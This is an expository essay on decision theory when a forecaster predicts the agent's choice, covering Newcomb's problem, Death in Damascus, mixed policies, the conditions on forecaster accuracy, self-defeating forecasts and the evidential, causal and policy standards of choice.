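# Whether a best decision exists when others forecast the choice

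## A choice that someone else forecasts

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options whose results are uncertain. Its usual advice is to give each option a number for how good its prospects are and to take an option with the highest number. That advice is harder to follow when a forecaster has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. The value of an option may then depend on whether the forecaster expected it, and it is not obvious that any option is still best. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the first paper on Newcomb's problem. A closely related problem arises in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, whenever two players each try to guess the other's move.

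### The ordinary case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 100 points to her and the effort of studying subtracts 10. Of every 100 students in her position, 40 study, of whom 36 pass, and 60 do not study, of whom 30 pass. The conditional probability of passing is therefore 36/40, or 0.9, given studying and 30/60, or 0.5, given not studying. An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80 points, and that of not studying is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so she should study.

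A conditional probability measures the evidence one event gives about another, whether or not the first influences the second. Studying is evidence that a student will pass, and it also helps the student pass. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, the chance of heads on the second toss is 0.75. That chance rises to about 0.83 once the first toss has come up heads, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. In most everyday decisions, an act that is evidence for an outcome also influences it, so people don't have to ask whether evidence or influence matters. Much of the dispute about forecasters concerns decisions in which an act is evidence for an outcome it doesn't influence.

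The encyclopedia defines the option to recommend as one whose utility (the value the agent puts on it) "equals or exceeds the utility of every other option". If there are finitely many options and each has one finite value, such an option must exist. The agent can go through the list, keeping the best option so far, and the one she has at the end is at least as good as all the others. This argument doesn't depend on where the values come from, so it also applies to the student, whose choice affects her chance of passing.

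When someone forecasts an agent's choice and responds to the forecast, an option may no longer have a single value. The value then depends on both the option and the forecaster's response. The response rule specifies what the forecaster does after each possible prediction. With two options and two possible forecasts, there are four values instead of two. There is a best option for each forecast, but the agent has not seen the forecast, and her own choice is evidence about it.

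### Newcomb's problem

Nozick credited the first of the two standard cases to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent knows that a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). She also knows that a forecaster with an excellent record has already predicted her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was one-boxing.

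| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes a restatement by Nozick that describes neither box as transparent, while *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) puts the $1,000 in plain view. This difference doesn't affect the problem, since the agent knows about the $1,000 either way. Other conditions do matter, and *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states several that writers often leave implicit. The forecaster fills the boxes before the agent starts her final deliberation, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent has ample time to think and is free to reverse an earlier inclination. She cares only about the money, in proportion to its amount, and only about this one occasion,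 so she has no reputation to build for a later round.

Two arguments support opposite choices. The first compares expected payoffs. If the forecaster is right nine times in ten, whichever option the agent takes, her expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 given that she takes one box, and 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 given that she takes both. This strongly favours taking one box. The second argument is that the money is already either in the opaque box or not, and in both columns of the table, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates, meaning that it does better in every state of the world the agent might be facing.

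Nozick counted for Gardner the first 148 letters that readers sent to *Scientific American* about the puzzle. Readers favoured taking one box in 89 letters and both boxes in 37. In another 13 they called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, in five they proposed some form of cheating, and in four they argued that such a predictor could not exist. Specialists have not settled the matter either, and Neal observes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

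### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the second case in 1978, adapting an old story that Somerset Maugham had used in a 1934 play. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

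Gibbard and Harper let the man know how Death works, an addition that *Death in Damascus* reproduces. Death keeps an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly names the city where he will be. The man knows that the book has an entry for him for tomorrow, but not which city it gives.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
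|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | dies | lives |
| Go to Aleppo | lives | dies |

In Newcomb's table the same row is better in both columns, but here the better row changes from one column to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the man's position as "No decision is stable." If he finds himself settling on Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book names Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. If he then settles on Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer.

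The pattern also holds when one city is more attractive than the other. In an appendix to Harper's *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), Brian Skyrms describes the general form, in which confidence that one will do either of two acts makes the other look better, and the acts look equally good at exactly one degree of confidence between the two certainties. For example, suppose that Death never errs, that dying is worth 0, and that surviving is worth 2 in Damascus, where the man has his home, and 1 in Aleppo. If he gives probability *x* to his going to Aleppo, he must give the same probability to Death's waiting there. Staying is then worth 2*x* and going is worth 1 − *x*, so the two are equal at *x* = 1/3. Going looks better at *x* = 0.2 (0.8 against 0.4), and staying looks better at *x* = 0.6 (1.2 against 0.4).

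### Policies, mixed choices and fixed points

So far the agent has picked one option outright, but he could also choose at random. A policy lists the probability that an agent takes each option. "Always one-box" is a policy, and so is "one-box with probability 0.7". A policy that gives more than one option a positive probability is a mixed choice.

The payoff of a mixed choice depends on what the forecaster can see and how the forecaster reacts to it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning programs against a forecaster who reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and the forecaster's accuracy is *α*, the forecaster predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2*α*). In effect, the forecaster follows the policy with probability 2*α* − 1 and otherwise flips a fair coin.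 For *α* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.7, the forecaster predicts one-boxing with probability 0.66. With Newcomb's usual payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the policy's expected payoff is 0.66 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $660,300. At this accuracy, the expected payoff for any *p* is $101,000 + $799,000*p*, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes (*p* = 1).

In Nozick's problem, as Gardner printed it, a forecaster who expects the agent to choose by some random event leaves the second box empty. Writers on Death in Damascus usually assume instead that Death can foresee that the man will rely on a coin but not how the coin will land. These are different problems, and a description that omits how the forecaster responds to random choices doesn't determine what the options are worth.

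A recurring idea in this subject is the fixed point of a rule, which is a value that the rule sends back to itself. Suppose the organisers of a fair publish a forecast of attendance, and attendance will be 30 plus half the forecast. A forecast of 100 would draw 80 people, but a forecast of 60 would draw 60, so 60 is the fixed point. In the Damascus case, the rule goes from the city where the man expects to be to the city that then looks safer. Whichever city he expects to be in, the other looks safer, so neither is a fixed point. There is a fixed point if he can be unsure what he will do. Skyrms considers an agent who grows more confident that he will do whichever act currently looks better, and whose confidence doesn't change when neither looks better. For that agent, the balance point is a fixed point, which is *x* = 1/3 in the calculation above, or 1/2 if the man likes the two cities equally.

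### Three ways to lack a single best option

The simplest way for more than one option to be best is a tie. Two envelopes with $10 in each are both best by the encyclopedia's definition, with no forecaster involved. A forecaster can also create ties where we might not expect them. When the man in Damascus is at his balance point, staying, going, and every mixture of the two have the same expected value. Gibbard, in a passage that Harper quotes, objects that a mixed choice of this kind supports the alternatives as strongly as it supports itself. A tie may not trouble the agent, who can take either envelope, but it makes her choice harder to predict.

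There may also be no best option because the values approach a limit that no option reaches. This cannot happen with a finite list of options, but mixed choices turn two options into infinitely many policies, one for every probability *p* of one-boxing between 0 and 1. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the forecaster reads the policy without error and puts in the million whenever one-boxing is strictly more likely than two-boxing. Any policy with *p* above 1/2 is then worth $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − *p*), which is $1,000,400 at *p* = 0.6, $1,000,490 at 0.51 and $1,000,499 at 0.501. The value approaches $1,000,500 as *p* falls towards 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 the forecaster leaves the box empty and the value drops to $500. Any policy that wins the million can therefore be improved by lowering *p* slightly, although the gains soon become trivial.

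In Death in Damascus, the man chooses between two cities, not from an endless series of ever better options. Given what he now expects himself to do, one city looks strictly better than the other, except at the balance point, where they look equally good. But choosing a city changes what he expects, and the other city then looks better. Decision theorists call an option ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is sure of having chosen it, so neither city is ratifiable.

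Which of these situations an agent is in can depend on what "best" means. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the two most influential standards as different maximisations. The evidential standard ranks options by expected value given that the agent takes them, while the causal standard ranks them by the expected value they would produce if something outside the situation set the choice. A third standard, the policy standard, ranks whole policies and counts the forecaster's response to each.

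The evidential, causal and policy standards yield different results for a man who likes both cities equally and faces a Death who never errs in predicting an outright choice. On the evidential standard, the cities tie and both are best, because he dies whether he stays or goes. On the causal standard, each city stops being best as soon as he settles on it. For the policy standard, we assume that Death foresees the man's probabilities but not the result of his coin toss, and picks each city with the probability that the man's policy gives it. A man who goes to Aleppo with probability *p* then survives with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 for either outright choice and 0.18 at *p* = 0.9, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 only for a fair coin, so there is a single best policy on this standard.

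In Newcomb's problem with a forecaster who is right nine times in ten, the standards disagree in another way. Each yields exactly one best option, but they differ on which. The evidential standard favours taking one box, and so does the policy standard if the forecaster reads policies as described above. The causal standard favours taking both boxes.

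## Stating how accurate the forecaster is and checking that it can be

Before comparing the options, we need to know what the forecaster predicts, what it does with the prediction, and how often it is right. Many descriptions give only the accuracy, as a single percentage. But a figure such as 90% can mean several things, and for some agents, no forecaster could be that accurate.

### What the forecaster predicts and how it responds

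A forecaster may predict the agent's act, the probabilities in her policy, or the reasoning that leads to her decision. The difference hardly matters if the agent is certain to one-box, but it does if she randomises. Suppose she one-boxes with probability 0.7, and the forecaster knows this but cannot foresee the random draw. It can forecast her policy perfectly, but if it has to name an act, its best option is to predict one-boxing every time, and it will be wrong in 30% of cases. If she tosses a fair coin, it will be right only half the time. A claim of 90% accuracy about acts therefore assumes that agents randomise very little or that the forecaster can foresee the random draws. A forecaster that reproduces the agent's reasoning, perhaps by simulating it, also learns what she would do in circumstances that never arise.

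The response rule has to cover agents who randomise too. The table gives three such rules for Newcomb's problem, with the expected payoff under each for the agent who one-boxes with probability 0.7.

| What the forecaster does with a policy it has read | Chance of the million | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the opaque box empty if she randomises at all | 0 | $300 |
| Fills it with the same probability that she one-boxes | 0.7 | $700,300 |
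| Fills it if she is more likely to one-box than not | 1 | $1,000,300 |

Nozick adopted the rule in the top row. Neal finds it unmotivated and compares it to a rule that leaves the box empty whenever the agent's reasoning involves logarithms. He credits the rule in the middle row to Scott Aaronson and points out that it preserves the original dispute, because the evidential standard recommends one-boxing with probability 1 and the causal standard recommends two-boxing with probability 1. Under this rule, a forecaster that knows the agent's policy exactly can still predict the act poorly. If we treat the forecaster's random draw as its prediction, the draw matches the act with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, or only 0.5 for an agent who tosses a fair coin.

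The description must also specify whether the agent sees the forecast before she chooses. If she does, the forecast can influence her choice, and some levels of accuracy that are easy to achieve if the forecast is kept secret become impossible.

### Accuracy for an observer and accuracy for the agent

The accuracy that matters in Newcomb's problem is the probability that the forecast is right *given the option the agent takes*, which can differ from the forecaster's overall success rate. Suppose 90 of every 100 people take both boxes and the forecaster predicts two-boxing for everyone. Its accuracy is 90% overall, but 100% for two-boxers and 0% for one-boxers, who all get nothing. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first thought the puzzle was about a forecaster of this kind. He thought it obvious that nearly everyone would take both boxes, and that a forecaster could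 therefore be about 90% accurate without any skill.

Neal rules this out by requiring that an outside observer would find the forecaster right in a proportion *R* of cases among people who take one box, and in the same proportion among people who take both. He allows that the two figures could differ somewhat, but makes them equal for simplicity.

To show that ordinary methods can meet this condition, he describes a forecaster that sorts people into categories. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% are in a category in which 55% one-box. If the forecaster predicts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it also predicts one-boxing for a randomly selected 13.9% of people in the larger category, it is right about 77% of each group. No scheme that uses only these two categories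 can be more accurate than this while being equally accurate for both groups.

An agent can't simply adopt the observer's figure, because she knows things about herself that the observer averages over. Neal therefore adds the condition that nothing she knows while deliberating, including how her deliberation is going, should change the probability *R* she gives to the forecast being right if she takes one box, or if she takes both.

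The observer's condition can hold while the agent's fails, as his example with randomising participants shows. Half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The forecaster can tell which half each person belongs to but cannot foresee the random draws, so it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first half and two-boxing for everyone in the second. Out of 1,000 participants, 500 take one box, and the forecaster is right about the 400 of them who come from the first half. It is also right about 400 of the 500 who take both boxes, so an observer would correctly report 80% accuracy for each option.

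A participant who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can deduce that the forecaster has predicted one-boxing and that the million is in the box. She therefore knows that the forecast will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Based on the observer's 80%, her expected payoff would be $800,000 if she takes one box and $201,000 if she takes both. Given what she knows, the payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so taking both boxes is better even by the evidential standard.

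Before she learns the result of her random draw, she still gives the forecast an 80% chance of being right (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0). Neal suggests that when agents can randomise unpredictably, we might require only this weaker match with the observer's figure. But everyone in the example uses one of two policies, and a participant who reasons as above and then resolves to take both boxes no longer uses either, so she can't tell from the 80% record how the forecaster would have classified someone like that.

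The problem does not require randomising. In the example with two categories, someone who knows she is in the large category and how the forecaster treats it should think she has a 13.9% chance of finding the million whichever option she takes. But if she doesn't know her category, her choice is evidence about it. About 73% of one-boxers come from the small category, where the forecaster always predicts one-boxing. Across both categories, the chance of the million given that she one-boxes is again 77%. Neal concludes that agents can face a proper Newcomb problem if the forecaster uses facts that people don't usually know about themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants.

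In an intermediate case, an agent knows her category and the size of each category, but not how people in her own tend to choose. Neal calculates how confident she should be in the forecast if the forecaster is 70% accurate and she initially considers every rate of one-boxing equally likely. With two categories of equal size, she should be exactly 70% confident. If one of the two holds 80% of people, she should be about 72% confident if she belongs to it and about 63% confident if she belongs to the other.

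Neal applies the same test to a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. A single parent takes only the opaque box and wins the million. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra has asked her about nothing else. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and mutters that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that one. Viger, Hefer and Viger make fun of her, but Neal argues that she is right. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes and that Cassandra knows it too, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her situation is practically the same as if both boxes were transparent.

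We could repair the story by supposing she has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what philosophy students think about the problem. Her choice would then be evidence of what they usually do. But she might consider herself unusual, and Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers. Neal notes that such worries shrink as accuracy rises. It is easier to believe that you belong to an exceptional 10% than to an exceptional 0.01%.

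David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argued in 2011 that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified. On one reading, the forecast is right with a fixed probability given each choice. On another, the forecast and the choice are statistically independent. They say people disagree about what to do because they have different readings in mind. Neal replies that the second reading removes the forecasting skill that makes the problem interesting. Causal decision theorists don't need that reading either, because they can agree that the agent's choice is evidence about the forecast while denying that it affects the forecast. This seems a good answer to the specific ambiguity Wolpert and Benford allege. Their broader complaint is stronger, since the usual statement of the problem doesn't say what the agent knows about the forecaster's method, and the case of the philosophy student shows that this can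 determine what the agent should do.

### When the agent sees the forecast

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can infer from a full box that the forecaster predicted one-boxing, and from an empty box that it predicted two-boxing. She can let her choice depend on what she sees. If she doesn't randomise, she has four possible policies, and we can check both possible forecasts for each.

| Policy | If the forecast is one-boxing (box full) | If the forecast is two-boxing (box empty) | Forecasts that come true |
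|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | she takes one: right | she takes one: wrong | 1 |
| Always take both | she takes both: wrong | she takes both: right | 1 |
| Take one only if the box is full | she takes one: right | she takes both: right | 2 |
| Take one only if the box is empty | she takes both: wrong | she takes one: wrong | 0 |

A forecaster that knows the agent's policy can be right about anyone who always does the same thing. It will also be right about the agent who takes one box only if it is full, but its accuracy doesn't determine what she gets. She gets $1,000,000 if it predicts one-boxing and $1,000 if it predicts two-boxing, and either forecast would be correct. To say what her policy is worth, we would have to add a rule for how the forecaster chooses between them.

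The agent who takes one box only if the box is empty makes every forecast false. Neal concludes from these last two policies that scenarios with transparent boxes are not entirely coherent. A forecaster may still have an excellent record if very few agents behave this way. But it could not be right about every agent who might play, because the game allows policies that it cannot forecast correctly.

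One way out is to have the forecaster predict what the agent would do if she found the box full, and fill the box only if she would then take just that box. This question has a correct answer for all four policies. The agent who always takes one box and the agent who takes one only if the box is full both receive the million. The agent who always takes both receives $1,000. The defiant agent, who would take both if the box were full, finds it empty, takes only that box, and gets nothing. The forecaster is right about her too, although nobody ever observes the choice it predicted.

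### An agent who works the forecast out

Hiding the forecast may not be enough if the agent can calculate it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some agents are unpredictable for this reason. His agent is "contrapredictive", meaning that she values escaping prediction more than any difference between the options. He assumes that she chooses rationally, can take any of the options, knows what information the forecaster has, and can work out what follows from it before she must choose.

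Suppose the forecaster's information correctly implies that the chooser will take a certain option. She can draw the same inference, so she knows what the forecast is. She then takes a different option, which makes the forecast false and contradicts the assumption. This proves that the information either implies no forecast or implies a wrong one. In Scriven's view, this result is stronger than the familiar point that people may defy a forecast they hear, because it holds even when the forecast is secret.

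The forecaster can't solve the problem by allowing for her defiance and predicting the opposite, because she can calculate the revised forecast too, and she defies the final one. Scriven uses an experiment to answer the objection that if we knew everything about her, she would have to do what we predicted. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing forecaster might have announced the opposite, but a random guess has one chance in two of matching that forecaster's announcement. The chance that no guess has matched is one in four after two rounds, and it halves with each further round. If he keeps defying every guess, he has almost certainly defied one that full knowledge would have produced.

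He notes exceptions to his theorem. A forecaster with information that the agent doesn't know about can predict her successfully until she discovers it. He also considers forecasts of how often she will choose from a certain group of options. If the forecast is *r*% of the time, she can prove it wrong by choosing from that group (100 − *r*)% of the time. This fails only when *r* is 50, because she would then do exactly what the forecaster predicted.

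In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, published the following year, Lewis and Richardson raised a more serious difficulty. The proof needs both the forecaster and the agent to finish their calculations. If the forecaster runs out of time, its failure shows only that it needed a better computer. If the agent does, she never discovers the forecast, so she can't defy it. Each may have to calculate for longer if the other does, and Scriven gives no reason to think that both can have enough time at once.

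For example, suppose the forecaster and the agent each need one more step than the other uses, because each has to trace everything the other does. If the forecaster has 1,000 steps, the agent needs 1,001, but then the forecaster would have needed 1,002. For any agent with a fixed limit, there is a forecaster powerful enough to predict her, and for any such forecaster, there is an agent powerful enough to avoid prediction. It doesn't follow that some agent can avoid prediction by every forecaster, as Scriven wanted to establish. Lewis and Richardson also consider an agent with no limit, who puts off her choice until she has finished calculating. They answer that a forecaster could be unlimited too, and that both would then calculate forever unless both can finish, which is the assumption in dispute.

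The reply succeeds against Scriven's general claim, but it doesn't help a forecaster when the boxes are transparent, because the defiant agent can see the prediction without calculating it. The reply also shows that anyone describing a hidden forecast should say whether the agent can duplicate it. This matters more in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem. A Newcomb agent who wants only money would take both boxes whichever forecast she discovered, so a forecast of two-boxing would still be correct. The man in Damascus wants to falsify whichever entry he finds in Death's book, which makes him contrapredictive in Scriven's sense. Death can predict him reliably only if he cannot reproduce Death's calculation.

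### Forecasts that people react to

Economists faced a version of this problem much earlier. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Herbert Simon reached a more hopeful conclusion about election forecasts, as did Grunberg and Modigliani about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the result. Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let a reaction function *R* give the share that results from each announced share. A forecast *a* comes true if it is a fixed point of *R*, so that *R*(*a*) = *a*. If *R* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. An announcement of 0 can't lead to a share below 0, and an announcement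 of 1 can't lead to a share above 1. So as the announcement rises from 0 to 1, the actual share starts at or above the announced share and ends at or below it. Because *R* has no jumps, the two must be equal for at least one announcement.

Suppose a candidate would receive 60% if nobody published a forecast, but some supporters stay home when she seems comfortably ahead. Each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% lowers her share by half a point, so her actual share is 0.85 − 0.5 × the announced share. If a pollster announces 60%, she will get 55%. If the pollster announces 55% instead, she will get 57.5%. The forecast that comes true is 0.85/1.5, or about 56.7%. A pollster who kept announcing the latest result would approach this figure, because each error is half the size of the one before.

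Now suppose the reaction has a jump. The candidate gets 55% of the vote if the forecast gives her 50% or less, but only 45% if it gives her more, because a tenth of the electorate then deserts her. No forecast can be correct, because those up to 50% are too low and those above 50% are too high. Scriven used a case like this against Simon, and he thought such jumps plausible in real elections because the predicted winner changes at 50%. A smaller jump can still allow a correct forecast. If only 3% of the electorate deserted her, she would get 52%, and a forecast of 52% would be correct.

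*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, including Richard Henshel, consider continuous reactions unrealistic and conclude that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. Strictly speaking, no electorate reacts continuously, because votes come in whole numbers. With 100 voters and the first reaction function, rounded down to a whole vote, announcing 56 votes produces 57 and announcing 57 produces 56, so no forecast is exactly right. But an error of one vote is unlikely to trouble the pollster, whereas the jump at 50% causes an error of at least five percentage points. In practice only large jumps matter, and how common they are is an empirical question that the theorem does not answer.

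Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, emphasises that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If people took the pollster in the example above only half as seriously, the correct announcement would be 58% instead of 56.7%. Economists have disagreed about how far the result extends. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even in economies that are otherwise well behaved.

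A more recent result does not require continuity, because it lets the forecaster randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that if outcomes are bounded, a forecaster can efficiently learn to make forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, however sharply people react. This agreement must hold across a collection of checks, such as those within particular groups of people. In the election with a jump, the pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50% or 50.1%. The candidate would get 55% after one announcement and 45% after the other, so the average forecast of 50.05% would be very close to the average result of 50%, although each single forecast would be wrong by about five points.

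Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every such check and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose people react to a forecast in a way that makes the announced probability of an event its true probability. A forecast of 50% is then correct but predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss, even though a forecast of 100% would have made the event certain. As with the agent who takes one box only if it is full, more than one forecast would be correct, so requiring forecasts to be correct doesn't determine which one the forecaster makes.

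People react to being told how accurate a forecaster is. Neal imagines telling participants that the forecaster is 70% accurate and finding that their choices can then be predicted with only 65% accuracy. Telling them 65% might lower it to 60%, and so on until no stated accuracy above 50% could be true. He thinks this unlikely, because people who trust the forecaster less may take both boxes more often without becoming harder to predict.

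A little evidence supports him. In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), which he discusses, 40 participants faced a small Newcomb problem after answering several dozen questions about other games. The experimenters told them that a computer program had already predicted their choice, and that 92% of people who took one box, but only 17% of those who took both, had found the larger prize. No such program existed, but the experimenters found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. These figures are well below the accuracy the participants were told about, and are probably still too high, since the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people. They do suggest that experimenters could achieve a modest accuracy and state it honestly.

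### What perfect accuracy adds

In Newcomb's problem, perfect accuracy rules out two of the four payoffs, $1,001,000 and nothing. The agent can then be sure of $1,000,000 given that she takes one box and $1,000 given that she takes both. At 99.9% accuracy, all four payoffs remain possible. The argument for taking both boxes compares the two payoffs in each column of the table, and perfect accuracy rules out one payoff in each pair.

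No record of success can prove that a forecaster is perfect. A forecaster who is right 99.9% of the time still has about a 37% chance of making 1,000 correct forecasts in a row. Neal declines to consider perfect forecasters because he doesn't see how one could exist, or how an agent could be certain that she had met one. In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, Schlesinger (1977) goes further and denies that any evidence could establish the forecaster's proficiency. That seems too strong for a moderately accurate forecaster who keeps the forecasts secret, since we could test one the way we test a medical diagnosis.

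Perfect accuracy can also be a conclusion instead of an assumption. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) models the forecaster as a player who loses something whenever its forecast is wrong. The agent thinks there is some chance that the forecaster will be able to observe her strategy and change the contents of the box accordingly. If she cares only about expected money, she takes one box when she puts this chance at 0.1% or more, and both when she puts it lower. The forecaster knows what she believes, works out what she will do, and is right in either case. This explains the accuracy, but only by dropping the condition that nobody can change the contents of the box once the agent starts to deliberate. The forecaster is also perfect only about what the agent does in equilibrium, and an initial forecast could be wrong if she acted against her own interest.

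Whether a perfect forecast leaves the agent a choice depends partly on what we mean by a choice. Neal requires only that she be free to reconsider in the ordinary sense, which doesn't imply that her decision is undetermined. Lewis and Richardson likewise use "free" in a sense that leaves open whether the choice is predictable, since otherwise the word would settle the dispute by definition. In this sense, an agent who can't see the forecast can still take either one box or both, and the forecaster is merely right about which she will take. Scriven is concerned with a more demanding ability, doing the opposite of whatever someone predicts. He concludes that even God could know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or by depriving us of that ability. If the boxes are transparent and the forecaster cannot be wrong, the agent must lack this ability, because taking one box only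 when it is empty would prove the forecaster wrong.

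## Choosing the standard for "best"

Even when we know the forecaster's accuracy and response rule, we need a way to rank the agent's options. The evidential, causal and policy standards all average the payoffs over the possible forecasts, but they weight the forecasts by different probabilities, which can reverse the ranking in Newcomb's problem.

### Three formulas

Let *u*(*a*, *f*) be the payoff of option *a* when the forecast is *f*. On the evidential standard, the value of an option is

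*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*f* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *f*).

The sum covers every possible forecast, and P(*f* | *a*) is the probability of forecast *f* given that the agent takes *a*. Her choice therefore counts as evidence of what the forecaster predicted.

On the causal standard, the value is

*U*(*a*) = Σ P(*f* if *a*) × *u*(*a*, *f*),

where P(*f* if *a*) is the probability that the forecast would be *f* if she were to take *a*. She cannot change a forecast that already exists, so this probability is the same for every option. It is simply how likely she now thinks the forecast is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of making "if" precise. Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a conditional sentence, such as "if I took one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Brian Skyrms and David Lewis instead average over complete descriptions of whatever the agent cannot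 influence. This avoids a difficulty with chance events, since there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. For Newcomb's problem, all these versions recommend the same choice.

The policy standard gives a value to a whole policy *π*, which takes option *a* with probability *π*(*a*):

*W*(*π*) = Σ *π*(*a*) × P(*f* | *π*) × *u*(*a*, *f*).

This sum covers every pair of an option and a forecast. P(*f* | *π*) comes from the response rule and is the probability of forecast *f* when the forecaster faces policy *π*. This form of the formula assumes that the forecaster can't foresee the agent's random draw.

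To apply the formulas to Newcomb's problem, let *M* be the large prize, *K* the small one, and *R* the accuracy of the forecast given either choice. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full.

| Standard | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | *RM* | (1 − *R*)*M* + *K* |
| Causal | *qM* | *qM* + *K* |

Under the policy standard, an agent who one-boxes with probability *p* gets *r*(*p*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*K* on average, where *r*(*p*) is the probability that the forecaster fills the box for someone with that policy.

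The causal calculation must take into account that the agent's choice affects whether the forecast is right. If the forecaster predicted one-boxing, the agent would make the prediction wrong by taking both boxes, and would get $1,000 more by doing so. Taking both boxes is also worth $1,000 more if the forecaster predicted two-boxing. Suppose we instead listed the possibilities as "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", and gave the first a fixed probability of *R*, as if the agent could not affect it. Taking both boxes would no longer dominate, because when the forecast is right, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. We would get the evidential values back and wrongly conclude that the causal standard favours one box.

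### The accuracy at which one-boxing becomes best

The evidential standard favours one box when *RM* is greater than (1 − *R*)*M* + *K*. Collecting the terms in *R* gives 2*RM* > *M* + *K*, and dividing by 2*M* gives

*R* > 1/2 + *K*/(2*M*).

The threshold is 0.5005 for prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, and 0.55 for prizes of 10 and 1. So the forecaster needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss, unless the small prize is a large fraction of the big one.

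Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, presumed everybody would take both if the forecaster were right only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth $600,000 on the evidential standard and taking both is worth $401,000. Neal thinks many people would still take one box. He also notes that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price assume 95% accuracy when they argue for taking one box because one-boxers get more on average, although their argument would apply equally at 51%.

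If the forecaster is more accurate about one group than the other, the average of the two accuracies must exceed the threshold for the evidential standard to favour one box. Neal considers a forecaster who is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, an average of 55%. Taking one box is worth $200,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000, so the standard favours one box even though four out of five one-boxers leave with nothing. Neal wonders whether people who accept the standard would follow it here.

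The same threshold appears on the policy standard with the forecaster described earlier, who follows the agent's policy with probability 2*R* − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin. The expected payoff is

*W*(*p*) = (1 − *R*)*M* + *K* + *p*[(2*R* − 1)*M* − *K*].

If the term in square brackets is positive, the agent should always take one box, and if it is negative, she should always take both. When *R* = 1/2 + *K*/(2*M*), the term is zero and *p* makes no difference. For example, with prizes of 10 and 1 and an accuracy of 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports the same tie for these prizes. In its simulations, a program that searched over policies took both boxes when the accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above.

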